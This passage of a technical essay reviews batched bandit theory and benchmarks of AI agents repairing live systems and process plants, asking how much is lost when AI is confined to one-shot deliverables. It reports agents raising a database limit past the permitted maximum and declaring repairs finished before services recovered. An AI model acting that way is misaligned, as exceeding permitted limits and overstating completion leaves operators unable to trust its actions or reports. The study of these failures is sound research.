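Gao and colleagues' simulations use a default setting of 50,000 trials, three rounds, γ = 1 and three arms with average rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. The schedule they derive for the worst case ends the first round after 484 trials, about 161 per arm. The threshold for dropping an arm is then 0.27, so a gap of 0.1 is too small to act on. The second round ends after about 10,700 trials, when the threshold is 0.058. The method will usually drop both weaker arms at that point and give the remaining 39,300 trials to the best one. Its regret is then about 710, compared with 3,300 for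 an equal split throughout. Gao and colleagues found that four rounds seemed to be enough to approach the performance of a standard algorithm that updates after every trial.

### Why a handful of rounds is enough

The two-round case shows where the general result comes from. Suppose the learner splits t₁ trials equally between two arms, then uses the better-looking one for the rest of the T trials. Rewards vary with a standard deviation of about 1, and the gap between the arms is at most 1. If the gap is near 1, the first round adds regret of about t₁. If the gap is around 1/√t₁, the learner may not detect it through the noise and may commit to the wrong arm, which adds regret of about T/√t₁. A longer first round increases the regret in the first case and reduces it in the second. The two balance at t₁ = T^(2/3). For a million trials, that is a first round of 10,000 trials and a worst-case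 regret of about 10,000.

With more rounds, the learner makes the same trade repeatedly. By trial t_(m−1) it has detected any gap much larger than 1/√t_(m−1), so round m costs at most about t_m/√t_(m−1). The best schedule makes these costs equal. It starts with t₁ = a and continues with t_m = a·√t_(m−1), and the worst-case regret is about a. Since the last round must end at T,

a = T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))).

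Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, proved this growth rate for two arms. Gao and colleagues extended it to K arms, where the regret also grows with √K. Both teams proved that no other M-round method can do much better. For a million trials, leaving out constants and logarithms, the formulas give these values:

| Rounds | Learner studies results after trial | Worst-case regret |
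|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700; 139,000 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1,600; 63,000; 398,000 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 1,250; 44,000; 263,000; 640,000 | 1,250 |
| Full adaptivity | every trial | 1,000 |

Looking at the results once removes 99% of the worst-case regret. Gwern mentions a similar pattern in queueing, where almost all the gain comes from letting each customer choose between two queues, and a third or fourth choice adds little. So the claim about non-adaptive solutions is correct, but it isn't a reason to keep an AI continuously in charge of an experiment.

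The table's figures should not be put into the formula for the share of value kept, because each row has a different worst case. The worst case for one round is a pair of arms that differ greatly, while for full adaptivity it is a pair about 0.001 apart. With a pair that close, even a learner that split its trials equally regardless of the results would lose only about 500.

Limiting feedback to M rounds multiplies the worst-case regret over T trials by T^(1/(2(2^M − 1))), compared with full adaptivity. Each extra round slightly more than halves the exponent, which reduces the factor to roughly its square root. For a million trials, the factor is 10 with two rounds, 2.7 with three, 1.6 with four and 1.25 with five. If the number of trials is squared, only about one more round is needed to keep the factor the same. For example, four rounds give a factor of 1.6 for a million trials, and five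 give the same for a trillion. The required number of rounds therefore grows as log log T.

When one of two arms is much better, a schedule should be held to a stricter standard, because a fully adaptive learner finds the better arm quickly. That learner's regret is about ln(T)/Δ, where T is the number of trials and Δ is the gap between the arms. For a million trials and a gap of 0.5, this is about 28. The five-round schedule in the table uses no results until trial 1,250, when its regret is already about 310.

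To stay close to the ideal for every gap, the learner needs to make each decision after b times as many trials as the last, where b is constant. It then decides after at most b times as many trials as it needed. With M rounds and T trials, b = T^(1/M), which for a million trials is 16 with five rounds, 4 with ten and 2 with twenty. The number of rounds therefore has to grow roughly as log T, but even twenty is tiny compared with a million updates. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues, 2020) gives a method that does this and also adjusts the size of each round to earlier results. Its bound adds up 1/Δ over the inferior arms, where Δ is an arm's gap from the best, while the earlier bound multiplied the number of arms by the largest 1/Δ. With ten arms, one of them 0.1 below the best and eight of them 1 below, the sum is 18 and the product is 100.

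The timing of the rounds can matter more than their number. Five equal rounds would delay the first look at the results until trial 200,000. With a gap near 1, the regret would also be on the order of 200,000, about twenty times worse than with two well-timed rounds. Perchet and colleagues note that equal rounds are common in the statistics of clinical trials.

One simulation compared five well-timed rounds with an adaptive algorithm called UCB2, which used about 50. The two arms had normally distributed rewards, with averages 0.1 apart. The five-round design had lower regret for totals between 10,000 and 40,000 trials. Elsewhere UCB2 generally had lower regret, except when rewards had many extreme values. But in a study that checks patients' infection status six months after an intervention, three rounds take a year and a half. UCB2 could use as many as 56, which would take 28 years.

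### Records, drift and delay

A batched learner has to carry good records from one round to the next. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* that a learner with K arms and W bits of memory needs at least on the order of K/W rounds to keep regret near the minimum. In the hard case they construct, low regret requires about K bits about which arms are good, and only W bits carry over between rounds. With 1,000 arms and a 100-bit summary, that means about ten rounds. A full table of averages for 1,000 arms would take about 20,000 bits, roughly a page of text, so the limit should matter only when the person or AI designing the next round sees a short summary instead of the data.

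The assumption that average rewards stay fixed is more often wrong. Esfandiari and colleagues also let rewards change arbitrarily, and measure regret against the best single arm in hindsight. Over T trials split into B rounds, regret is at least of order T/B, because rewards can change just after a round starts and the learner can't respond until it ends. With five rounds, the learner could lose about 200,000 in reward over a million trials. To match a learner that adapts after every trial, it needs at least about √(T/K) rounds, where K is the number of arms, or about 700 for a million trials with two arms.

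Few markets are that hostile. In a milder model, the best arm changes occasionally and stays the same in between. *Improved Analysis of Adaptive Task Allocation and Non-Stationary Processing Times* (2026) uses this idea to prove a lower bound for assigning tasks to candidates of unknown speed, with the learner having to learn from scratch in every period. Suppose the best arm changes every 10,000 trials. Even a fully adaptive learner then loses about √10,000 = 100 per period, so it loses 10,000 over a million trials, instead of the 1,000 it would lose if the best arm never changed. A batched learner would need its three or four rounds in every period, or 300 to 400 in all.

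Drift can also make an adaptive method do worse than a fixed test. Suppose two versions both sell to 4% of visitors on weekdays and 6% at weekends. A bandit splits 1,000 weekday visitors equally. Version A happens to sell slightly more, so the bandit sends it 800 of the 1,000 weekend visitors. In the pooled results, A appears to sell to 5.2% of visitors and B to 4.6%, only because a larger share of A's visitors came at the weekend. Splitting the weekend visitors equally too would have avoided the error.

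*AExGym* (2024), a set of benchmarks for adaptive experiments, shows this happening in simulation. The simulated tests update ten times, every 12 hours or every day, which the paper describes as existing practice. The bandits include Thompson sampling, which tries each arm with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far. When average rewards drifted, simple versions did much worse than an equal split. On data from a field experiment with ten arms, simple Thompson sampling did 1.8% worse than an equal split, and a related method that used context did 0.5% better. A gain of half a per cent might not justify the added complexity.

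Delayed effects, by contrast, slow down every learner. If a page gets 10,000 visitors a day and the company wants to know who still subscribes after 30 days, 300,000 people will arrive before the first result. An AI running the test without interruption would wait as long for that result as an analyst who looks once a month. Perchet and colleagues point out that cancer trials often measure survival after one or three years. When effects are this slow, an uninterrupted loop gains little over a few rounds, so splitting the work into one-shot deliverables should keep much of its value. A company could get results sooner by measuring clicks, but the version that gets the most clicks may not be the one that keeps the most subscribers.

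### Different users and unknown difficulty

Companies may also want to show different versions to different people. In a linear contextual bandit, the learner sees d numbers that describe the user and each option, and the average reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. Ruan, Yang and Zhou prove in *Linear Bandits with Limited Adaptivity and Learning Distributional Optimal Design* (2021) that about log log T rounds still suffice if these numbers are drawn at random. They also cite a proof that the learner needs about √T rounds, or 1,000 for a million trials, if an adversary chooses the numbers.

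A learner that watches every result but rarely changes its policy does much better against such an adversary. Ruan and colleagues show that it needs only about d·log T policy changes, or 140 with ten features. Most of the damage therefore comes from ignoring results during a round rather than from keeping the same policy for a long time. A company could avoid much of this damage by having simple software monitor the results and request a new policy when they warrant one.

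Some of these guarantees apply only to very large experiments. Zhang, Ji and Zhou (2022) point out in *Almost Optimal Batch-Regret Tradeoff for Batch Linear Contextual Bandits* that the log log T method of Ruan and colleagues requires T to exceed roughly d³². With two features, that is over four billion trials. The simpler method that Zhang, Ji and Zhou propose works whenever T is at least d.

Learning in few rounds is also harder when the difficulty of the problem is unknown. Jiang and Ma (2025), in *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits*, study two arms whose average rewards vary smoothly with the user's features. The difficulty depends on how often the arms are nearly tied. The first round can be short if near ties are rare but should be longer if they are common. A fully adaptive learner doesn't need to know the difficulty, and *Batched Nonparametric Contextual Bandits*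 (2024) shows that a learner that does know it can match full adaptivity with about log log T updates.

Jiang and Ma prove that, with a small fixed number of rounds, a learner without such knowledge can have about T^ψ times the regret of an informed learner with the same number of rounds, where T is the number of trials and ψ is above zero. Solving their equations for one user feature and their standard smoothness setting gives ψ = 0.24 for two rounds and about 0.10 for three. For a million trials, leaving out constants and logarithms, the factor is about 28 with two rounds and 4 with three. This gap disappears once the number of rounds reaches the order of log log T. A company that is unsure how hard its problem is therefore has good reason to pay for a third or fourth round.

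### Tasks in which actions change the state

An action in a plant changes the plant's state, whereas one trial in a bandit problem doesn't affect what the next one can reveal. Some of the plant's states can be reached only through a particular series of actions. Reinforcement learning covers such tasks. The controller the AI hands over is then a policy, a rule that picks an action for each state. The number of rounds is the number of times the AI has to replace the policy after studying what happened.

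Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, call each replacement a deployment and allow a large but manageable amount of data from each one. For a broad class of tasks with H steps, they prove that in the worst case the number of deployments must grow almost in proportion to H, even if each deployment tries a mixture of policies. If each deployment uses a single policy with no randomness, it must grow with d·H, where d is the number of features that describe a situation. They also give algorithms that come close to these limits.

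Suppose a task works like a combination lock, with 48 steps, ten possible actions at each, and a wrong action ending the attempt. In a deployment of a million random attempts, about one will get the first six steps right. The next deployment can repeat those six and explore the following six, so the whole task takes about eight deployments. Doing it in one deployment would take about 10⁴⁸ attempts. Huang and colleagues give the example of Breakout, a video game in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall. Early policies never reach a screen with most of the bricks gone, so their data contain nothing about how to play it. In medicine, patients may abandon a treatment whose first stage fails, which leaves too little data about the later stages.

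This takes many more rounds than log log T, but the number can still be small compared with the number of attempts. *A General Framework for Sequential Decision-Making under Adaptivity Constraints* (2023) gives a method whose regret over N attempts stays near √N while the number of rounds grows only with d·H and powers of log N. Huang and colleagues note that fewer deployments may be enough if the learner can reach every state within the first few steps. A cooling plant that operators keep within a narrow temperature range is probably closer to that case than to a combination lock.

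The most restrictive arrangement is learning from an existing dataset, with no further experiments. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020) considers a learner that cannot adapt its queries but otherwise has very favorable conditions. An ideal helper chooses the data, knowing everything except which of the possible tasks is the real one. Each data point gives the exact reward and the exact probabilities of what happens next. The learner also knows that the value of an action is a weighted sum of d known features. Some tasks still require about (1/(1 − γ))^d data points, where γ, a number below 1, is the weight given to rewards one step later. With γ = 0.9 and d = 20, that is 10²⁰. A learner that can choose each query after seeing the last answer can solve some of these tasks easily.

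The difficulty is that an action's value equals its immediate reward plus γ times the value of what follows, so observing the reward reveals only the difference between two unknown values. In the hard tasks, the part that matters can cancel out of that difference. The information needed to solve the task lies in a tiny region whose location differs from task to task. No dataset of reasonable size can cover every possible location, but an adaptive learner can use its first observations to find the right one.

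Zanette constructed these tasks to be hard, and also lists cases where fixed data work well. If a task has few enough states and actions, one exact observation of each action in each state is enough. A linear bandit with exact feedback needs d observations, and a task with H steps needs d·H. Ordinary operating records, such as those from a chiller plant always run in much the same way, contain far less than Zanette's ideal dataset. Missing data are probably a more common obstacle in practice than the exponential worst case.

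### What this means for product tests

An A/B test followed by a launch is a two-round experiment. The first round is the visitors in the test, and the second is everyone who uses the product afterwards. Suppose a million people will use a page before its next redesign, and two candidate versions sell to 12% and 10% of visitors. If the old practice is to pick a version by coin toss, it loses 10,000 sales on average. A test on 50,000 visitors loses 500 and almost always finds the better version. The test therefore achieves 95% of the improvement over a coin toss that an imaginary AI loop would achieve if it lost no sales.

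Small differences are harder to detect. If the versions sell to 10.2% and 10% of visitors, choosing by coin toss loses only 1,000 sales on average, and the same test picks the wrong version about 23% of the time. Its total expected loss is about 490 sales, so it keeps roughly half of the value. A test on 300,000 visitors would be wrong only about 3% of the time and keep about 65%. These shares assume an AI loop that loses no sales. The true shares are higher, because a real loop would also lose some, since any method needs several hundred thousand visitors to detect such a small difference reliably.

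Large online systems already work in rounds for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Perchet and colleagues report that technical constraints often force internet advertisers to handle data in batches, and that they usually choose the batch size for convenience. Zhang and colleagues mention that updating the policies of large advertising and recommendation systems takes time and money. Huang, Chen and colleagues note that a new recommendation policy also has to pass internal safety and practicality tests before it goes live, although the system can then collect a lot of data quickly. The realistic alternative to splitting the task is therefore often an AI that updates once or twice a day, so splitting is less of a disadvantage than a comparison with an AI that updates after every observation suggests.

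The choice between a bandit and a fixed test depends largely on when the losses occur. A news site choosing a headline gets most of an article's readers within a day, so a bandit is attractive because a long test would use up much of the audience. A company choosing a checkout page that will last for years loses little during a two-week test. It may also want to know how much better the winner is, and a bandit collects little data on the losing version. Gwern argues that adaptive methods are also better at identifying the best arm, but accepts that a fixed sample is ideal when the experimenter wants equally precise estimates of every arm and all arms are equally noisy. Strong weekday or holiday effects also favor a fixed split.

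Most of the work in an A/B test already consists of producing deliverables. Engineers write the new version, and analysts write a plan that specifies the measure of success, the number of visitors and the date of the first look at the results. After each round, the analysts write a report and managers decide what to launch. An AI could produce the code, the plan and the report without access to the live site. Conventional software assigns visitors to versions and records what they do. If a version breaks the checkout page, the test has to stop before the round ends, but a simple alarm can stop it within minutes.

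An AI can turn even a fully adaptive bandit into a deliverable by handing over a controller that runs it. Batched successive elimination takes only a few lines of code, as does Thompson sampling for a yes-or-no outcome such as a sale. Engineers could test the algorithm the AI chose on simulated visitors before using it on real ones.

However, bandit theory takes the list of arms as given, while product teams often get their next idea from the last result. If each of ten improvements depends on what the previous test showed, the team needs ten rounds, however many visitors each round includes. If each test takes two weeks and each design takes one, the ten rounds take 30 weeks. An AI that delivered each design within an hour would cut the total to about 20 weeks, and having it run the tests too would save hardly any more time.

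## Tests of AI agents on live computer systems and process plants

An on-call engineer has minutes to act, rather than the two weeks a product team can wait for a test result, because users suffer until the fault is fixed. The right next step also often depends on how the service responded to the previous one. Researchers now test AI agents on this work. An agent here is a language model that a program calls repeatedly, so that it can issue a command, read the output and choose the next command. Few of the tests compare an agent with a version of itself that can only produce one-shot deliverables. But they do compare agents designed to check the system more or less often, and the logs show where checking again made a difference.

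### One incident at a time

Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, gave agents 90 broken systems to repair, one at a time. Each system is a web application made of many small programs that run on Kubernetes, the standard software for managing programs across a group of servers. The benchmark injects a fault into the working application, such as a wrong network port or a failing disk, while simulated users send requests. The agent submits a written diagnosis and then tries to repair the system. A check on the live system tests whether the fault is gone and the service is healthy again.

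Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, diagnosed the most faults (72.6%), and Stratus, an agent built for reliability work, mitigated the most (78.5%), meaning it stopped the failure. Both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code also had the best rate for diagnosing and mitigating a fault in the same run, 60.7%. All these figures come from runs without background noise. When the benchmark added brief, harmless disturbances, every agent diagnosed fewer faults, because the agents tended to settle on the first anomaly they found.

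An agent must submit its diagnosis before it starts the repair, so the results give some idea of what would happen if it delivered only the diagnosis. Stratus both diagnosed and repaired the fault in 54.8% of runs. In another 23.7% it repaired the system after a wrong diagnosis, so 30% of its repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. For Claude Code the share is about 20%. An engineer who received only the wrong diagnosis and acted on it would probably have repaired fewer of those systems.

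Clark and colleagues give two explanations for these apparently lucky repairs. Sometimes the agent recognised a symptom and applied a stock remedy that worked whatever the cause, and a written instruction could have contained the same remedy. In other runs the first attempt failed, so the agent dropped its hypothesis and tried something else. Stratus made an average of 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one, so a plan that allowed only one attempt would have lost some repairs even when the diagnosis was correct. Stratus can also undo a failed attempt before trying again, which Clark and colleagues credit for its high repair rate.

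More feedback didn't help where an agent never looked in the right place. Stratus both diagnosed and repaired the fault in 17.9% of runs on 13 problems of kinds that earlier benchmarks lacked, compared with 63.7% of runs on problems taken from those benchmarks. In one of the new problems, a disk occasionally fails to read. Stratus and Claude Code each tried it three times, and both blamed the application every time and never proposed examining the disk.

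Some of the other new problems are metastable failures, in which an overload sustains itself after its trigger has gone. In one, programs give up on a connection after 50 milliseconds and retry up to 30 times. The benchmark sends 3,000 requests a second and briefly slows the processors. Requests time out, all the programs retry at once, and the retries keep the system overloaded after the processors recover, so waiting doesn't fix it. No agent identified both of the interacting causes in any of the metastable problems.

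*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 20 incidents, allowing an hour for each. The best configuration, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest reasoning setting, passed 64.3% of its runs. This figure isn't comparable with SREGym's because *Incident-Arena*'s checks are stricter. To pass, the service must stay within healthy limits under traffic for three minutes after the agent stops. The repair must also survive a restart or a repeat of whatever triggered the fault, and the agent must not have changed anything outside its permitted scope.

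Logs of nearly 3,000 runs show that taking the right actions was often not enough to pass. Agents took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 runs they took every action in the reference solution, but only 59% of those runs passed. In about half of the 672 failures, the repair was correct but the agent declared the job finished before the service had recovered. A queue of delayed work might still be draining, or duplicated records left by the fault might not have been cleaned up. Nearly all the other failures broke a safety check, often because the agent broke its own repair. In 38 runs, for example, it fixed a limit on database connections and then raised it past the permitted maximum.

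A fixed plan would also leave damage behind unless its author foresaw it, so someone has to keep watching after the last step. But a fixed plan would avoid the spoiled repairs, because it stops when its steps are done. A controller that keeps adjusting a healthy plant can do worse than one that has been switched off. Among runs that reached the full fix, 70% passed if the agent changed nothing afterwards and 53% if it went on making changes. Some of that gap may arise because agents kept working when the service still looked unhealthy, but the pattern also held within individual tasks. On 11 of the 12 tasks with enough data, agents that stopped within two minutes of their last correct action did better than those that carried on for five minutes or more, by 20 percentage points on average.

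More reasoning was a poor substitute for checking. Among the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, a difference that could be due to chance, while the cost per run more than doubled. Even on paper, a correct diagnosis often didn't lead to a good plan. In R2Act, a benchmark cited by Fu and colleagues, between 39.5% and 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action.

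### Sixty faults in an hour

Faults in real services can overlap, so *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) doesn't pause for marking after each one. It keeps an application running for a nominal 90 minutes and injects about sixty faults during the first hour, at a rate that rises fourfold. Each fault lasts four to twelve minutes before the benchmark removes it, and about six are active at any moment. Some are crude, such as a cut network connection. Others are plausible code changes that pass the usual tests but contain a hidden defect, which an agent can repair by rolling back to the previous version.

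The benchmark does not tell the agent when a fault begins. The agent sees only a stream of alerts, and in one of the three applications 76% of the alerts could belong to more than one active fault. The benchmark calls the agent every two minutes, starting it afresh with the full alert history and any notes it saved, and gives it up to 110 seconds to investigate and act. Each fault lasts for only two to six calls.

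The score follows each fault through three stages. Let a = 1 if the agent groups at least one of the fault's alerts into an incident that the scorer can match to that fault. Let b = 1 if it names exactly the right service and the right faulty component, and c = 1 if it repairs the fault before the benchmark removes it. Then

score = 100 × (1 − d/2) × the average over all faults of (a + ab + abc)/3,

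where d is 1 if the agent attempted a forbidden operation, such as deleting the whole deployment, and 0 otherwise. No agent attempted one. Suppose there are four faults, and the agent takes one through all three stages, groups the alerts of another but blames the wrong component, and misses the other two. It scores 100 × (1 + 1/3)/4 = 33.3.

An agent that grouped the alerts of every fault and did nothing else would score 33.3, so the best score, 41.3, is little evidence of successful repairs. No method repaired more than 2.4% of faults in time. Only one method took any fault through all three stages, completing one of 57 in one run and two of 59 in another.

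The table compares seven of the ten methods. Tian and colleagues ran each AI method with two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and the paired figures are in that order. The last column gives failed and slow user requests as a percentage of those in a run where nobody intervened, so a figure above 100 is worse than doing nothing.

| Method | How it decides | Score | Faults repaired | User trouble |
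|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | Rules group the alerts, then one model call writes a plan | 41.3 / 31.3 | 1.7% / 1.7% | 92 / 85 |
| Runbook | A fixed table of alerts and responses, with no AI | 33.5 | 2.4% | 111 |
| Orbit | Step by step, with a detailed record kept between calls | 25.6 / 25.9 | 0% / 0% | 93 / 99 |
| ReAct | Step by step, up to ten steps per call | 25.4 / 16.3 | 0.6% / 0% | 87 / 101 |
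| RAG | One model call groups the alerts and writes a plan | 23.5 / 8.2 | 0% / 0% | 151 / 94 |
| Claude Code | Step by step, with its own notes | 13.4 / 14.3 | 0% / 0% | 103 / 81 |
| Codex | Step by step, in one continuing conversation | 8.1 / 20.4 | 1.1% / 2.3% | 132 / 86 |

The cleanest comparison is between Keep-agent and RAG. Both collect the same logs, send the model the same kind of prompt once per interval and carry out its plan as written. But Keep-agent uses a conventional rule engine to group the alerts, which adds 18 points to the score with Kimi K2.5 and 23 with GPT-5.6 Luna. ReAct, which can check the system after every step within an interval, scored well below Keep-agent and used nearly ten times as many tokens (the word fragments in which model use is measured). On this evidence, planning only once every two minutes does not hurt performance if simple software has already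 sorted the incoming information.

Keep-agent combines two of the ways to split a loop. People wrote the grouping rules once, as they would for a handed-over controller, and the model then supplies a short plan at each interval. Someone could in principle read each plan before it runs, but that would mean reading 30 plans an hour. Faults are short-lived, so each minute of reading would leave less time to act before the fault ends.

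The runbook is the simplest kind of handed-over controller. It rolls a service back when errors or delays rise, restarts crashed programs and adds copies of overloaded ones, trying one action per incident. It came second on score and first on repairs. An AI could write such a table in advance, and engineers could check every line, but Tian and colleagues didn't test that. These results also can't be used to calculate a share of value kept, because the step-by-step agents score below the runbook, which makes the denominator negative if the runbook is the old-practice baseline.

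The user-trouble figures show that RAG with Kimi K2.5 left users about 50% worse off than no action would have. It executed 68 actions in its three runs, and 47% of them touched no service with a live fault. But Keep-agent acted about as often and was off target about as often, and it left users slightly better off than no action would have. The measure is also noisy, and each figure rests on a comparison with a single recording of an untouched system. Orbit never acted on the system, yet its figures are 93 and 99. OpsMem, a diagnosis method that isn't in the table, took only five actions in three runs with Kimi K2.5, yet its figure is 124. RAG probably did harm users in those runs, but the runbook's 111 could easily be due to chance.

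Delay explains some of the missed repairs. Most alert rules fire only after a problem has lasted a minute, and the alert may then wait up to two minutes for the next call. With Kimi K2.5, the methods that grouped many alerts took around three minutes to detect a typical fault, which leaves one minute of a four-minute fault. In one successful case, Keep-agent rolled back a bad software version three minutes after the fault began, and the service recovered with two minutes to spare. Claude Code faced the same kind of fault in another application, but first tried two configuration changes and a patch that the benchmark's safety rules rejected. It made the right rollback two minutes before the fault ended, too late for it to take effect.

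Wrong remedies were the bigger problem. The agents usually found the faulty service but chose an action that didn't fix it. Of ReAct's 46 actions with Kimi K2.5, 44 targeted a service with a live fault that was never repaired. With more calls per fault, the agents might have noticed the failure and tried again, as Stratus did in SREGym.

Tian and colleagues also ran ReAct under lighter loads. With five faults per run it repaired half of them and scored 38.9, with ten it repaired 18% and scored 34.8, and in the full marathon it repaired 0.6% and scored 25.4. These results don't isolate the effect of the number of simultaneous faults, because the short runs also left every fault in place until the end and differed from the marathon in equipment, fault schedule and time between calls. The longer fault lifetimes alone might account for much of the difference, in which case performance depends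 on how many update intervals fit into the life of a fault.

The low absolute scores don't show the limit of what AI can do. Tian and colleagues chose two inexpensive models, kept the budget under $8 per run, and designed the load as a stress test rather than a typical hour. ReAct's score on one application ranged from 7.3 to 20.1 across different fault schedules, so small gaps in the table mean little. Stronger models would probably do better. On Incident-Arena's single incidents, GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of runs averaged over its reasoning settings, against 37% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 28% for GPT-5.6 Terra. It is hard to guess how much of that improvement would carry over to overlapping faults, because a model that knows the right remedy still has to apply it within a few minutes.

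### Whole plans against one step at a time

An agent can write out all its actions before it starts, or choose each one after seeing the result of the last. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) argue that the right choice depends on how predictable the environment is. They also report a study in which complete plans were as accurate as step-by-step work and used a third to a half of the tokens. They treat this result as a challenge to step-by-step planning as the default, and say that their claim about predictability still lacks a clean test.

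In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), Otani, Bhutani and colleagues gave four models about 3,000 questions that require several lookups in a database or in Wikipedia. One example is whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. A step-by-step agent looks up Google, reads the answer, looks up Instagram and so on. A whole-plan agent writes all four operations at once, with placeholders such as "the result of step 2" where a later lookup needs an earlier answer. Software then runs the plan, and the model sees the results only if an operation fails, in which case it writes a new plan for the remaining steps.

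Working step by step and planning ahead scored within four percentage points of each other in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. Qwen3-235B scored ten points higher on the Wikipedia questions when it worked step by step, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 15 and 17 points lower on two of the database sets. On those two sets, Gemini 3 Flash repeated a failed lookup word for word on 29% and 36% of the questions when it worked step by step, and on no more than 2% when it planned ahead. Otani and colleagues suspect that having to rewrite the rest of the plan led it to reconsider its approach. When they made the tools stricter, so that more lookups failed, scores fell to a similar degree under both approaches.

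The model is called again whenever something fails, so these whole plans run in a closed loop and don't count as fixed plans for the question of confining AI to deliverables. The arrangement is like sampling a plant only when a measurement crosses a limit. It works well here because a failed lookup returns an obvious error, whereas a badly chosen pump speed returns none and the water slowly gets warmer. The database also stays the same while the agent works. In the one-number model, this is a plant with almost no disturbance, where a plan written in advance loses little. A failed lookup uses some tokens but does no damage.

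In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models either for a complete plan or for the next one to three actions, given a record of what had happened so far. All 12 did better at predicting the next few actions than at writing complete plans. The gap was small for GPT-5 (77.4% correct against 74.5%) and much larger for GPT-4o (57.6% against 19.5%). When predicting the next actions, every model became less accurate as the number of actions rose from one to three.

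Some of that decline is expected, because a model that gets each action right 90% of the time, independently, gets three in a row right 73% of the time. An agent working step by step also has to get all three right, unless it can notice a mistake and recover. The benchmark doesn't test whether it would recover, because another language model graded the answers and nobody carried them out. The short-range questions also begin from a record of earlier steps, so the model doesn't have to deal with its own earlier errors. Otani and colleagues ran their plans and allowed them to be repaired, which is probably the main reason the two studies seem to disagree.

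Another result from Sun and colleagues is harder to dismiss. Adding irrelevant tools to the list of available ones lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 22 points on complete plans and by 7 on the next few actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 12 points and 1 point. Each additional step in a complete plan is another chance to pick a wrong tool, and the model sees no intermediate result that could reveal the mistake. Most of the weaker models' scores hardly changed on either task, though several of these models had produced few correct plans even without the extra tools.

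Sun and colleagues also had three models carry out tasks in two simulated environments. The models did better when they wrote a plan first in five of six comparisons, usually by a small margin. Results improved in all six when Gemini 3 Pro criticised the plan and the original model revised it. In one environment, GPT-4o's average reward was 0.54 without a plan, 0.56 with one and 0.63 with a revised one. This mildly supports splitting work into one-shot deliverables, because a plan written in advance can be reviewed before it is carried out. However, the reviewing model seems to have had hidden information about the tasks, which an engineer approving a real plan wouldn't have.

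### Recovering from faults in simulated process plants

In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) use language models to choose how to recover when equipment in a process plant fails, and they check every proposed action in a simulator before it goes to the plant. The tests ran in a closed loop, but the plants were also simulated.

The work passes through a series of programs:

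1. Conventional monitoring software detects the fault and identifies it.
2. A language model reads a structured description of the plant and picks a safe operating state to aim for.
3. A further model call proposes the valve and pump commands, or the new setpoints, that should lead there.
4. A simulator with the same fault predicts the result, and fixed rules check it against the plant's safety limits.
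5. If the proposal fails, the models get a description of what went wrong and try again. If no proposal passes within the limit, a conventional safety system takes over.

One of the plants was a chemical reactor with three standard control loops, which hold the inflow, liquid level and temperature at their setpoints. The AI only supplied new setpoints, typically once per run. In one test, deposits built up on the cooling surface. The temperature loop opened the cooling valve all the way, but the reactor kept heating up. The AI then lowered the inflow setpoint. Less material reacted, so there was less heat to remove, and the reactor settled at a safe temperature with lower output.

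With the fast temperature loop at its limit, recovery depended on how quickly the slower AI layer responded. A model call took two or three seconds, but complete runs averaged 30 to 55 seconds because they included database queries, simulations, checks and repeated attempts. That is fast enough for the slow plants in the study. Vyas and colleagues say it is too slow for plants that need a response within milliseconds, and they suggest computing the responses offline beforehand. That would mean handing over a finished controller, which the separation principle supports for some plants, but they didn't build one.

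With the small model GPT-4.1-mini, an acceptable AI proposal reached the reactor in 28 of 30 runs, compared with 23 for the older GPT-4o-mini. The difference came from the ten runs in which a cooling valve was stuck almost shut. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all ten, after about two rejected proposals per run, while GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four. The other plant, a set of four mixing tanks, required a new decision at every stage of a batch. GPT-4.1-mini handled all 50 runs with a fault, and GPT-4o-mini handled 41.

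Checking a model's proposed actions before use can prevent bad actions, but the plant still needs a source of good ones. When the main pump was failing, GPT-4o-mini correctly proposed switching on everything the recovery required, but it often proposed switching on the failing pump as well. The check rejected these proposals, but in five of the nine runs that needed a correction, the model never produced an acceptable one.

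The check was easier than it would be in a real plant, because the simulator was given the correct fault and had to predict only another simulation. In a real plant, worn valves, noisy sensors and unmodelled faults would make its predictions less reliable, as Vyas and colleagues acknowledge. They also mention experiments in which a language model controls equipment more directly. In one from 2023, the model received a building's sensor readings at every time step, chose the heating or cooling action, and performed about as well as a controller trained by reinforcement learning.

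None of this measures how much the AI's recovery plans are worth. Vyas and colleagues counted a run as a failure whenever the conventional safety system took over, even if the plant kept running. They didn't report how much production that fallback would have saved by itself, or how well an ordinary fault-tolerant controller would have handled the same faults.

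## Clinical trials of insulin dosing by advice and by automatic control

The reactor tests had no comparison group, but researchers have studied insulin dosing for diabetes, a closed-loop job, in dozens of randomised trials. Patients can set the dose themselves with a glucose sensor and a pump, software can advise them or their doctors at intervals, or the pump can adjust the dose by itself every few minutes.

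In type 1 diabetes the body has lost the cells that make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages blood vessels and nerves over the years, while too much can make a patient confused or unconscious within about an hour. The plant in this loop is the patient's body, and the disturbances are food, exercise, stress and illness. A sensor under the skin reports glucose every few minutes. A pump delivers a background trickle of insulin (basal insulin) and larger doses (boluses) for meals or high readings.

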